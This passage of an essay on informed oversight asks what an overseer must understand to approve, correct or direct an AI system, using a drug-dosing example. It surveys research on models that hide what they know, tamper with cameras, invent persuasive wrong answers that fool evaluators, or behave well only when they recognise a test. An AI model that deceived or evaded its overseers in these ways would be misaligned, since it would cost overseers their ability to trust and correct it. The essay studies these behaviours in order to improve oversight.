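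Surprise checks can shift the odds that a process gives true answers everywhere. Suppose some claims that look impossible to check can be checked with great effort, and a process that gives true answers only where it expects checks gets half of these claims wrong. Passing five such checks would then multiply odds of 7 to 1 by 2⁵, to 224 to 1. If nobody can check a claim at all, or if the process can tell when a check is coming, the overseer has to learn something about the process itself.

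### Reverse engineering, or only the facts

Dai replied to Zhu that HCH would have to take the theorem-proving system apart, work out how and why it succeeds, and then reason the same way. Christiano had assumed that a tree need only be a modest multiple of the size of the systems it dominates. Dai doubted this, because understanding an opaque algorithm might require new theory and far more work than running it.

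He then drew a more damaging conclusion, that a scheme with a fully informed overseer seemed unlikely to keep up with its rivals. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each meant to improve its score. If the overseer understands everything the model does, and the overseer's ratings determine the steps, the overseer is in effect writing the program by hand, one small change at a time. This would be slower than ordinary programming, which can't compete with machine learning on many tasks.

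Dai asked whether the overseer needed to understand only enough to make sure that the model wasn't doing something malign. Christiano said instead that the overseer has to know the facts the model "knows", whether or not they suggest bad intentions, but doesn't have to fully understand what the model does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He thought that the fitted line probably "knows" nothing that a person doesn't, yet running the method is much easier than designing the line by hand.

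If the data were doses for patients with different levels of kidney function, the method would find a line that starts at 40 mg and rises by 1.6 mg for each percentage point of kidney function. Anyone with the data and those two numbers has everything the line contains, without needing to retrace the calculation that found it.

Larger models are harder. Christiano worked through several kinds of reasoning that training might find:

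- A model might draw deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A tree with access to the training data can see that the rules explain it well, come to believe them, and follow the deductions.
- A model might simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation then contains a great deal about Alice and Bob, but the tree has to work out which atoms make up Bob, and what their movements imply about his mood.
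- A model might use a method that works but that no person would have thought of, such as filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off a single entry as its forecast. The tree can learn that the forecasts are good. Finding out what the other entries mean, and whether to trust them, is the hard part.

Christiano didn't expect every good method to have a clear argument for it. Without one, the tree would have to trust the method because it succeeds, and then search for an interpretation of the numbers that explains both the constraints and the success. He hoped this search would not be much harder than finding the method, but he called the discussion speculative.

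### Getting a model to report what it knows

At the end of 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, isolated the problem of interpretation in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021). In its example, a model is trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions that lead to predicted scenes people will like. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they go on showing happy people whatever is really happening. The model that predicted the scenes "knows" about the tampering, and the problem is to get it to report this. *ARC's first technical report* describes the central difficulty as learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a person's.

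The natural approach is to train a second component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about it, using questions people know the answers to. The reporter might become a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, or a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the cameras would conclude. Both give the same answers to every question that people can answer correctly, so, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, training does not favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is true.

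These correspond to two of the hypotheses in the table. The direct translator gives true answers everywhere, while the human simulator gives them only where people can check. Asking more questions won't separate them, and here the starting odds may favour the human simulator, because simulating a person might be simpler than translating an alien model of the world.

In 2022 the centre awarded prizes for proposals that might make training favour a translator over a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one group of them, which would reward variety in a reporter's answers. A human simulator ignores much of the predictor's state, so its answers should vary less than a translator's. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random number to pick one of the many possible worlds that fit the camera pictures, then answer as if that world were real.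 Its answers would vary a great deal without being any truer. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, this trick is also simpler than translating.

As of October 2026, nobody had solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is pessimistic about the prospects, as its title suggests. It formalizes the problem with diagrams of how an agent's choices depend on what it observes and what it is rewarded for. It makes some favorable assumptions, including that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables and that the person evaluating the agent has a correct picture of the world. Without shared variables, it is hard even to define success. The paper raises the question of what an honest answer would be when an agent is asked about something that has no counterpart in its own model of the world.

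Other researchers have looked for methods that often work, without any guarantee. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The method gives a language model a question with several possible answers and uses the model's internal states to identify which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, its balanced accuracy was between 0.70 and 0.87, where chance would give 0.25. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and it fell to the level found for questions the model didn't know the answer to when researchers had removed the knowledge. This would help an overseer who suspects that a system is hiding something in particular. But the test needs a list of possible answers, so it wouldn't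 reveal a second drug to an overseer who hadn't thought to list one.

To test methods like this one, researchers also need models that hide things on purpose. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke and Bhatnagar (2026) trained models to withhold solutions in a task about finding security flaws in software. The models withhold an answer only when they think the overseer doesn't know it, resist attempts to get it out of them, and keep the ability they are hiding. The strongest model resisted far better than earlier ones, which fell short in several ways. Success in extracting secrets from those earlier models may therefore be weak evidence that a method would work on a system that is really trying to keep a secret.

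Another approach relies on the model's own idea of a good evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how reliable the current one is. When people later use the model, they ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging. The hope is that the model has learned what better evaluators want and will extend the pattern to an ideal one. It could instead extend the pattern to an evaluator that is stricter but still misses what people miss, and its answers to checkable questions would look the same either way.

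### Whether this is a demand for understanding

Informed oversight requires the overseer to know what the system knows, which includes more than facts about the actual case. X in Christiano's definition can be any quantity, including the dose this patient would need if their kidneys worked at 50%, so a tree that dominates the system can answer every what-if question that the system could. The definition also covers the conclusions each side would draw from the same evidence, which Christiano particularly wanted to compare. Hills requires the ability to draw conclusions from reasons, among other abilities, for understanding. Reductionists would say that the tree understands, because they take understanding to be a great deal of well-connected knowledge.

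The standard is relative to the system, however, so informed oversight protects people from what a system knows and they don't, but not from what neither knows. A tree can match the knowledge of a model that has learned only the straight line from 40 mg to 200 mg, and both will get the dose wrong for a patient whose other organs are failing. A pharmacist who knows what the 40 mg stands for understands something that neither does. Similarly, a tree that trusts an intuition "because it works" may match Ramanujan without either of them knowing why the result is true.

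The definition also applies to the tree as a whole. On this account, if one helper finds the second drug and sends up a low rating for 80 mg, the training signal is right even if the person at the root doesn't understand the dose or even know about the second drug.

The definition still involves a person through E, the point of view from which the tree deserves trust. Whoever takes that position needs good reason to believe that the tree would find out whatever the system knows. A universal tree must also know everything this person knows, so the less they know, the easier it is for the tree to satisfy them. Limits on message length make that requirement harder to meet, because they cut off knowledge that a person can use only when reading a lot at once. People would therefore have to judge the tree from an equally limited point of view.

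One commenter objected that a judge with such gaps offers little reassurance. Christiano replied that a person who knows little chemistry but expects good results from an AI system should be fairly happy. The system might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought that overall the person should expect no safety problem. He agreed that a better definition wouldn't produce such statements. In the hospital example, someone who has never heard that one drug can slow the body's removal of another might trust a tree that never asks what else the patient is taking, while a pharmacist would notice the missing question.

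## Feeling that one understands, and being wrong about it

Someone who has never heard that one drug can slow the body's removal of another will find nothing missing in the explanation of the 80 mg dose, and will sincerely say that they understand it. If people could reliably tell when they understood something, an overseer could approve the answers they understood and send the rest for checking. Otherwise, somebody has to check the overseer's impression of understanding too.

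### Whether people can tell from the inside

Zagzebski (2001), in *Recovering Understanding*, holds that people who understand something can tell that they do. A person may know something without knowing that they know it, because knowledge depends partly on facts they can't check by reflection, such as whether the clock they looked at was running. She thinks understanding is different because it consists of seeing how things fit together, and people are directly aware of what they see in this way. In a passage that Grimm quotes, she writes that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". She adds that people troubled by sceptical doubts can trust this state more than virtually any other.

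The history of science is evidence against her view. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, mentions Galen, who attributed melancholy to black bile and presumably found the explanation deeply satisfying. Alchemists had the same experience. Ptolemy was sure that the Earth was at the center of the universe because otherwise, he thought, the days would not lengthen and shorten as they do.

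Trout thinks the feeling is a kind of confidence, and that two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight bias, produce much of it. Overconfident people are right less often than they expect to be, and hindsight bias makes people who know how something turned out think they would have predicted it. An overseer who reads "80 mg" before the reasons for it is exposed to both, because the reasons then seem to lead to the only possible dose. If the tree had answered 50 mg and argued for that, 50 mg might have seemed just as inevitable. Trout grants that the same feeling accompanied Darwin's theory of natural selection and the evidence for molecules, so it sometimes accompanies true explanations, but it does not show which explanations are true.

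Grimm notes that Zagzebski may mean only that anyone who understands something also understands that they do. On that reading, her claim survives these cases. Galen, for instance, is not a counterexample, because he didn't understand melancholy. But this reading doesn't help an overseer, because Galen would have given the same report as a doctor who did understand, and neither could have found the difference by reflecting harder.

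Grimm still thinks Zagzebski is close to something true. A believer in black bile grasps how the parts of his theory are supposed to depend on one another, and he can hardly be wrong that it makes sense to him. Grimm calls this subjective understanding. Objective understanding also requires the theory to be accurate, which reflection can't establish. An overseer whose tree gives the kidneys' share as 8% instead of the correct 80% has only subjective understanding of the resulting dose.

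Kvanvig has suggested that an inquiry properly ends at the moment when the pieces fall into place. Grimm replies that such moments differ. Someone who suddenly sees how to join nine dots with four straight lines can stop there, because the solution is in front of them, but someone who suddenly sees how part of the world works has usually found only the most likely explanation so far and should stay open to others. The explanation of a dose involves both kinds of insight. An overseer can see for themselves that 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 makes 0.4, but not that the kidneys remove 80% of the drug, and following the arithmetic may leave them satisfied with the figures that went into it too.

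In *Understanding and Transparency*, Grimm proposes a different sense in which understanding is transparent. A person who understands can "see through" the actual case to how things would be if something changed. He doesn't think they need to be able to put this into words. For example, infants of seven to ten months look longer when a bean bag flies out from behind a screen and there turns out to be nobody behind it, which suggests they have worked out that somebody must have thrown it. On this account, the ability that the what-if test measures shows understanding, and a person may have either that ability or the feeling of understanding without the other.

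### Separating the feeling from the ability

Philosophers of science distrusted the feeling long before Trout. Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the field in the mid-twentieth century, considered a sense of understanding a matter for psychology, since the same explanation may satisfy one person and puzzle another. He judged an explanation by whether the laws and circumstances it cites imply the event, or at least make it probable. Trout points out that Hempel still appealed to understanding in his own account. Hempel wrote that an explanation of this kind lets people understand why the event occurred, because it shows that the event was to be expected.

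Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, took up Trout's challenge in 2004. He agrees that a feeling guarantees nothing, but denies that this makes understanding irrelevant to science. He separates the feeling from the ability to use a theory, and holds that scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can say at once that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Similarly, an overseer who understands the dose can say, before calculating the new amount, that it would rise if the kidneys recovered.

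Trout and de Regt disagree about whether understanding is an objective property or depends on the skills and context of the people involved. But as *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out, both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answer questions and make predictions. On either account, an overseer's sincere report that an answer makes sense is not enough to show that they understand it.

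### How well people judge their own understanding

The feeling could still be a useful guide if it usually came with the ability. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this with everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants rated their understanding of how each one worked from 1 to 7. They then wrote detailed, step-by-step explanations of a few and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. Finally they read an expert's explanation.

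People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. They found the same result in different groups of people, but much less overconfidence about other kinds of knowledge, such as film plots and procedures. Overconfidence was greatest for devices with a large share of visible parts, which suggests that people mistake what they could find out by looking at a device for something they already know. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may overestimate their own understanding in the same way.

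In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. Participants who read that scientists had fully explained a phenomenon rated their own understanding of it higher than participants who read that scientists had not, although neither group had read an explanation. The effect disappeared when the explanation was secret, so it seems to come from having access to people who understand. The overseer at the root of a tree always has such access, since they can ask any helper for more detail, and may mistake the helpers' understanding for their own without having asked anything.

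People who read an explanation can still misjudge how well they understand it. Psychologists have often asked readers to rate their understanding of a text and then tested them on it. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko reported in 2007 that the correlation between ratings and test scores averaged about 0.27, where 0 means that the ratings carry no information about the scores and 1 means that they rank the texts perfectly.

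The evidence on AI explanations is similar. In two studies, with 40 and 107 participants, Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) gave people without technical training a display showing how much each factor had contributed to an AI model's predictions. In both, people became less confident that they understood the model when the researchers examined their understanding. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

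### When clarity ends the search

A mistaken feeling of understanding does more damage if it also stops people from looking further. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that it often does. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought enough about a question, and Nguyen thinks the sense of clarity is one such signal. This shortcut is usually sensible, but anyone who can produce the sense of clarity without the understanding can use it to make people stop thinking. Conspiracy theories do this by giving a single, easily applied explanation for everything. Nguyen thinks official scores and rankings can have the same effect, because a number is easy to compare and hides the judgments that went into it.

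A person who wants to deceive an overseer can offer a simple false explanation instead of a tangled argument that nobody can refute. Overseers are likely to suspect the tangled argument, but the simple explanation gives them the feeling of understanding they were hoping for.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a related worry in *Nature* in 2024 about scientists who use AI to read the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and judge papers. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand more deeply than they do because the AI's models predict well. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think the tools have no point of view when the tools reflect the views of whoever built them. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will produce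 more and understand less. They argue from earlier research on how people share knowledge and do not measure how often these illusions occur.

### Overseers whom wrong answers persuade

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary training on human approval can produce persuasive wrong answers without anyone intending it. They trained small language models, much weaker than current ones, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and rewarded them for answers that seemed good to people. Evaluators then had a few minutes to judge whether each answer was right. Approval went up after training, but the share of correct answers did not. Evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

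The trained models learned to select or invent evidence and to defend wrong answers with consistent arguments. They also wrote programs that failed in general but passed the simple tests an evaluator would think of. The evaluators had little time, and more would probably have helped. But the experiment suggests that an overseer's feeling of understanding becomes less reliable once a system trains against it.

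Other errors come from the overseer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that an AI system was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. The model answered three of the four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's answer every time.

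In the second study, 106 people each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They saw the model's answer with its written argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They got 74% right, or 73% if they also had a list of research questions that the model suggested. The model was again right 75% of the time.

Researching the model's answers made people more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, and this held even when Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they were not accepting everything. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever people found support for one of the model's claims, they became surer of the model's conclusion. A wrong answer usually contains many true claims. For instance, an overseer who looks up the rival answer of 50 mg will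 find that kidneys working at a quarter of normal do remove a drug at a quarter of the normal rate, and may stop checking there.

Two newer papers suggest that more readable systems could make this worse. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, examine chain-of-thought, the steps that many language models write before their final answer. These steps resemble a person thinking, and products often show users a summary of them. Studies have found that the steps do not always match how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues argue that displaying them makes a system look capable of reasoning, and that people defer to it when they also believe it knows more than they do.

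Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they cite others. In one, many participants failed to notice that two explanations of the same model gave priority to opposite features. When an explanation contradicted established medical facts, some participants decided that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons. This goes too far for an overseer, who needs to see the 8% to have any chance of noticing that it is wrong. Their evidence does show that displaying reasons can do harm as well as good, and that the harm is greatest for people who know little about the subject.

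The displayed claims can have an effect even when they are true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe but chooses its evidence to suggest that the owner neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked to assess. They prove, for a mathematical model of debate, that many small biases like this can add up to a strong signal while the debater keeps winning honestly. The proof concerns what the transcript reveals and involves no human judges. But it identifies a gap in the guarantees for debate, which cover the verdict and not the other beliefs the judge forms from the debate.

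### Why a false sense of understanding can be worse than deference

Overseers who know they are deferring have reason to keep checking. They know that their confidence rests on the system's record, so they have to keep that record up to date and watch for cases it doesn't cover. Overseers who wrongly believe they understand an answer think they already know the reasons for it, so the record seems less important to them, and they may stop asking the tree for more.

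The harm done by a false feeling of understanding depends on how the system changes. Suppose a tree gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the overseer can have 100 checked. To the overseer, 900 answers seem clear, including 25 of the wrong ones, and 100 seem unclear, including the other 25. An overseer who has the unclear answers checked finds 25 errors. One who distrusts their own sense of clarity and has 100 answers checked at random can expect to find about 5. With these numbers, the feeling of understanding is a good guide to which answers need checking.

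Suppose that training on the overseer's approval makes every wrong answer seem clear, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest it might. The first overseer checks the unclear answers, finds no errors, and will probably conclude that the system has improved, although it still gives 50 wrong answers. The second overseer still expects to find 5 errors and has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. Checking unclear answers can catch more errors, but only checking answers that seem clear can show whether clarity is still a sign that an answer is right.

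No experiment described here directly compares overseers who falsely believe they understand with overseers who know they are deferring, so the claim that the first group checks less is a prediction. There is also evidence against it. People who know that a machine is better than they are at a task often pay less attention to signs that it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. So an overseer who admits to not understanding may approve everything. Deference is safer than false understanding only if the overseer or their organisation carries out the checks that deference requires.

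### Asking the overseer to predict

Much of the research above also suggests a remedy. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to write an explanation, before any expert corrected them. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson found in 2003 that readers who summarised a text some time after reading it judged their comprehension much more accurately than those who summarised it immediately or not at all. The delay probably helps because people then have to rely on what they still remember instead of what they have just read. So an overseer who has to explain the dose in their own words, or predict it for a new patient, may discover that they can't.

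Committing to an answer before seeing the system's answer may also help. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI, including asking them to decide first and making them wait for its suggestion. Among 199 participants, these measures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most, so a company that wants its reviewers to like their tools may remove these measures.

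Recchia and colleagues' figures suggest how useful independent judgment could be. The researchers also had ten people research the same 48 questions without seeing the model's answers. These people got 73% right, almost as many as the model. If their mistakes were independent of the model's, the two would agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. On the others, the model would be right only 53% of the time, so an overseer would know that those answers were little better than guesses. These estimates are optimistic, since some questions are hard for both people and the model. But people who research a question after seeing the answer lose much of this information, because the answer influences what they look for and how they interpret what they find.

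Recchia and colleagues also tested a weaker form of the remedy in their first study. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These participants were not significantly more accurate overall, but they moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong.

Such tests have three limits. The first is that people may lower their opinion of their understanding without changing their verdict. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people to explain how political policies work made them less sure that they understood the policies and moderated their views of them. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments, people again became less sure of their understanding, but their views did not become more moderate.

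Second, people who can predict a system's output may still miss its mistakes. In experiments with 3,800 people, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better than those who saw a black box. But people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had more information to process.

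Finally, the test can mislead if the tree also marks it. An overseer who has received the false figure of 8% will predict the wrong dose for the next patient. If the tree marks the prediction using the same figure, it will confirm the mistake, and the overseer will be surer that they understand. Only an answer from outside the tree, such as the level of the drug in a real patient's blood, would show that the overseer's understanding was only subjective.

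## What an overseer must understand to approve, correct or direct a system

An overseer who claims to understand the 80 mg dose could mean any of four things:

- *The reasons for this answer.* These are the 80%, the 25% and the way they combine.
- *The method of decomposition.* This is why the tree asked for those two figures, and which other questions a pharmacist would have asked.
- *The workings of the model.* A trained model might add up the routes by which the body removes a drug, or it might only follow a straight line that fits its training data.
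- *The aims.* These are what the dose is for, and how much risk of side effects is worth accepting.

Overseers approve or reject answers, find and repair errors, choose what the system should do next, and account for decisions to patients, courts and regulators. Someone may be able to do one of these jobs but not another.

### Approving an answer

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) separates oversight that requires a person to understand what an AI system did from oversight that requires only a yes or no. A person can approve an output without understanding any of it. For example, several coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) ask a person to allow or refuse a command when the person can't realistically assess what it will do in the time available.

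Lumbroso, a computer scientist, does not object to one-word approvals if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. He defines a rubber stamp as approval that would have been given whatever the output contained. An overseer who would approve a dose of 188 mg as readily as one of 80 mg is rubber-stamping, even if every answer so far has been right. A hospital could test for this by adding a few known errors to the answers its overseers review.

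By this definition, an overseer who doesn't know the reasons for a dose can still do more than rubber-stamp it. If a blood test reliably shows which doses are wrong, an overseer who rejects those is doing the job, much like someone who runs Freivalds's check. The overseer does need to know what the dose should achieve and which patients the test covers. They need to know more if the system may be withholding information, which is the problem of informed oversight.

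When there is no good check, Lumbroso proposes that the record also state, for every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. For the dose, the record might give the two figures, the dose if the kidneys worked at 50% (120 mg), and the fact that the calculation fails if the patient takes anything that slows removal of the drug by other organs. An overseer could then answer some what-if questions by reading the record.

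A system trained to win approval may fill in such a record with reasons that sound right and had no effect on its choice. Lumbroso's test for this has two parts:

1. A reader who took no part in the work sees only the record. They predict whether the choice would change if some stated fact were different.
2. The same model then answers the original question afresh, once as it stood and once with the fact changed, without seeing the record. The tester compares the two answers with the prediction.

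If the tester changes the patient's kidney function to 50% and the model still answers 80 mg, the stated reason may not have affected the answer. If the dose changes when the tester changes only the patient's room number, something the record doesn't mention may be affecting it. Lumbroso warns that either mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as unstable behaviour or missing context, so it calls for an investigation rather than a verdict. Passing these tests doesn't show that the answers are correct. The tree that takes the kidneys' share to be 8% would pass, because its record and its answers rest on the same wrong figure.

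### Finding and repairing an error

The patient in the earlier example needs 60 mg of the first drug instead of 80 mg because of a second drug. The tree misses this, and a blood test later shows that the average level of the first drug is a third higher than intended. The overseer now knows the right dose, but several changes to the calculation would have produced it. Those changes would lead to different doses for a new patient who takes no second drug and whose kidneys work at 50%, for whom the right dose is 120 mg.

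| Change that would give 60 mg | Dose for the new patient |
|---|---|
| The kidneys remove 93% of the drug, not 80% | 107 mg |
| The usual dose is 150 mg, not 200 mg | 90 mg |
| The first patient's kidneys work at 12.5%, not 25% | 120 mg |
| The second drug has halved removal by other organs | 120 mg |

Only the last is true. The third gives the new patient the right dose, but it would leave the first patient on 60 mg after stopping the second drug, when that patient would need 80 mg again. The overseer can't tell which change to make from the wrong answer alone.

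Wei Dai raised this problem for amplification in a discussion with Saunders about translation. Suppose a sentence has two possible meanings, and the target language forces the translator to choose one. Two large branches of the tree each estimate how likely one of the meanings is. If the tree chooses wrongly, the bad translation doesn't show which step in either branch was at fault. A programmer fixing ordinary translation software can use their own feel for the language to judge whether each part's output makes sense. Dai saw no way to do this in a tree whose members each see only a fragment.

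Saunders suggested working backwards from the final answer. An overseer who knows what that answer should be looks at the replies used to produce it, asks how each would have to change to make the answer more correct, and then does the same one level down. This is quick if somebody can identify the wrong reply at every step. In a tree of ten levels where everyone asks ten questions, getting from the root to one of a billion leaves takes about 90 judgments.

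Dai objected that the fault may lie in the person who combined the replies, or in several replies at once. Saunders answered that the ordinary training of neural networks has the same difficulty, and deals with it by adjusting everything a little and repeating. But in the dose example all three figures were correct, and the tree had no question about whether the patient was taking anything else. Adjusting the figures would make the tree worse for the next patient.

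Saunders gave an example in which a system breaks a vase because nobody in the tree knew that vases break. To correct this, the tree has to work out that knowing this fact would have led to a better decision, then store the fact where the tree can use it next time. Dai asked whether a tree could do this efficiently when each member understands so little of the original decision. He also asked what would happen if the tree lacked a whole concept that the person being copied had never learned, such as how speakers imply things without saying them. Christiano expected to handle errors differently, by adding each failure to a store of experience and trusting whatever process makes decisions from that store. He wanted the tree to make fewer errors than a rival system trained by trial and error, which doesn't require the tree to correct its errors the way the rival does.

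A pharmacist would fix the dose in minutes. They would check the 80% against the data sheet and the 25% against the blood test, find both right, and ask what else the patient was taking. To do this, they need to see the reasons for the answer, understand what the method leaves out, and know things about the subject that the tree may not contain. Written premises also help overseers catch mistakes. Lumbroso maintains a software tool and keeps records of its design decisions. One draft recommended switching an option off by default, but a collaborator checked the premise against the code and found that the option had been off since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and left the mistake in the record.

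Distillation removes the figures that the pharmacist would check. Developers can train the model further on the corrected answer of 60 mg, but it might learn any of the four changes in the table. To find out which, they would have to test it on cases where the changes would lead to different answers, or look inside the model.

### Choosing what the system should do next

Directing a system depends most on understanding the aims of the work. Lumbroso describes having AI systems build a whole mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He knew what the app had to let people do and why. He tried out each task, and the AI systems sent him screenshots and a reason for every design choice. When the text was too small, he told them that users had to take in the screen within a second, so that later choices could follow the same principle. He could verify the reasons that concerned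 the app's purpose, but he could only read and question the technical ones. This is one skilled person's report of his own work, and he grants that someone with his skill might have done as well with any method.

A doctor directing the dose tree is in a similar position. The patient has a dangerous infection, and the doctor must decide whether to accept more side effects for a better chance of controlling it. The doctor needs to know roughly what 80 mg and 100 mg would each do to this patient, but doesn't need skill with formulas. Some aims are also built into the method, where the doctor may not notice them. The tree's formula holds the drug's average level steady, but with some drugs the peak after each dose matters more. A doctor who doesn't know about that choice leaves part of the direction to whoever designed the questions.

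AI companies now face the same situation with their own research. Fortune reported in 2026, citing an Anthropic post, that the company's AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If they spend the same total time reading code as before, they spend an eighth as long on each line. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that coding agents now merge their work either after step-by-step human review or nearly autonomously.

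These are a company's figures about itself, published as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress, and it doesn't measure how much of the code the engineers understand. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results give some reason for concern about their understanding.

OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts are a clearer case of research that a model largely did. The company could rely on Lean for many of the proofs even if nobody there had followed them.

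Most research has no such checker. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers having AI systems do safety research at least as well as the best human experts, and starts with the difficulty of evaluating their work, which arises even if the systems aren't working against their users. If an AI system proposes a new way to train safer models, there may be no quick test of whether it works, so whoever decides to use it needs to understand the reasons for it or trust someone who does.

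Companies may put AI agents between researchers and the work, some supervising others, with a person at the top. Lumbroso points out that when each agent works for its supervisor's approval, the resulting errors compound across layers. If each of four layers passes on an accurate account 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the person at the top gets an accurate account about 81% of the time. Recorded reasons reduce the problem because someone at any level can examine them directly.

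### Understanding the model itself

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that developers be judged on how well they understand the models they build. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he accepts that behavioural tests are a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer. But he thinks they are a poor way to find out whether a model is safe, a point he returns to in *When can we trust model evaluations?*. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

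Under his proposal, evaluators would examine why a developer believes it understands its model well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. They would keep the behavioural tests and require more understanding as the model's abilities increased.

Understanding is hard to measure. Evaluators could ask developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations, which is close to the what-if test. Hubinger doubts that this is enough, because developers who can predict ordinary behaviour may still fail to predict the behaviour people fear, and evaluators cannot always create the situation that would trigger it, such as the factoring of Christiano's enormous number. Scoring an explanation of the model on a fixed set of inputs has the same weakness, since the dangerous input may not be among them.

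Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, can provide parts of such an explanation. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. They said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

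Methods like this one, or Dingeto's 2026 test for hidden answers, settle specific questions about a model, but they provide much less understanding than Hubinger wants developers to show.

Random checks can put an upper limit on the model's error rate, so the hospital has less need to understand how the model works. Someone still has to understand it when patients differ from those in the checks, when developers have to repair a distilled model, or when a system might behave differently where nobody is checking.

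### Accounting for a decision to others

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on what overseers must understand. It applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
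- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The list concerns the system and never requires an overseer to understand the reasons for a particular answer. A doctor could interpret "80 mg" correctly by knowing that it is a daily adult dose and how often the system is wrong for adults. The strictest rule covers systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical traits. In most cases two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they don't have to know how the system found it.

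Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes further requirements in other articles. Article 13 requires developers to state how accurate a system is and, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

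None of these duties binds anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Software that recommends doses would probably fall under the later date as a medical device. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit Article 14 and similar rules because those product laws protect people equally well.

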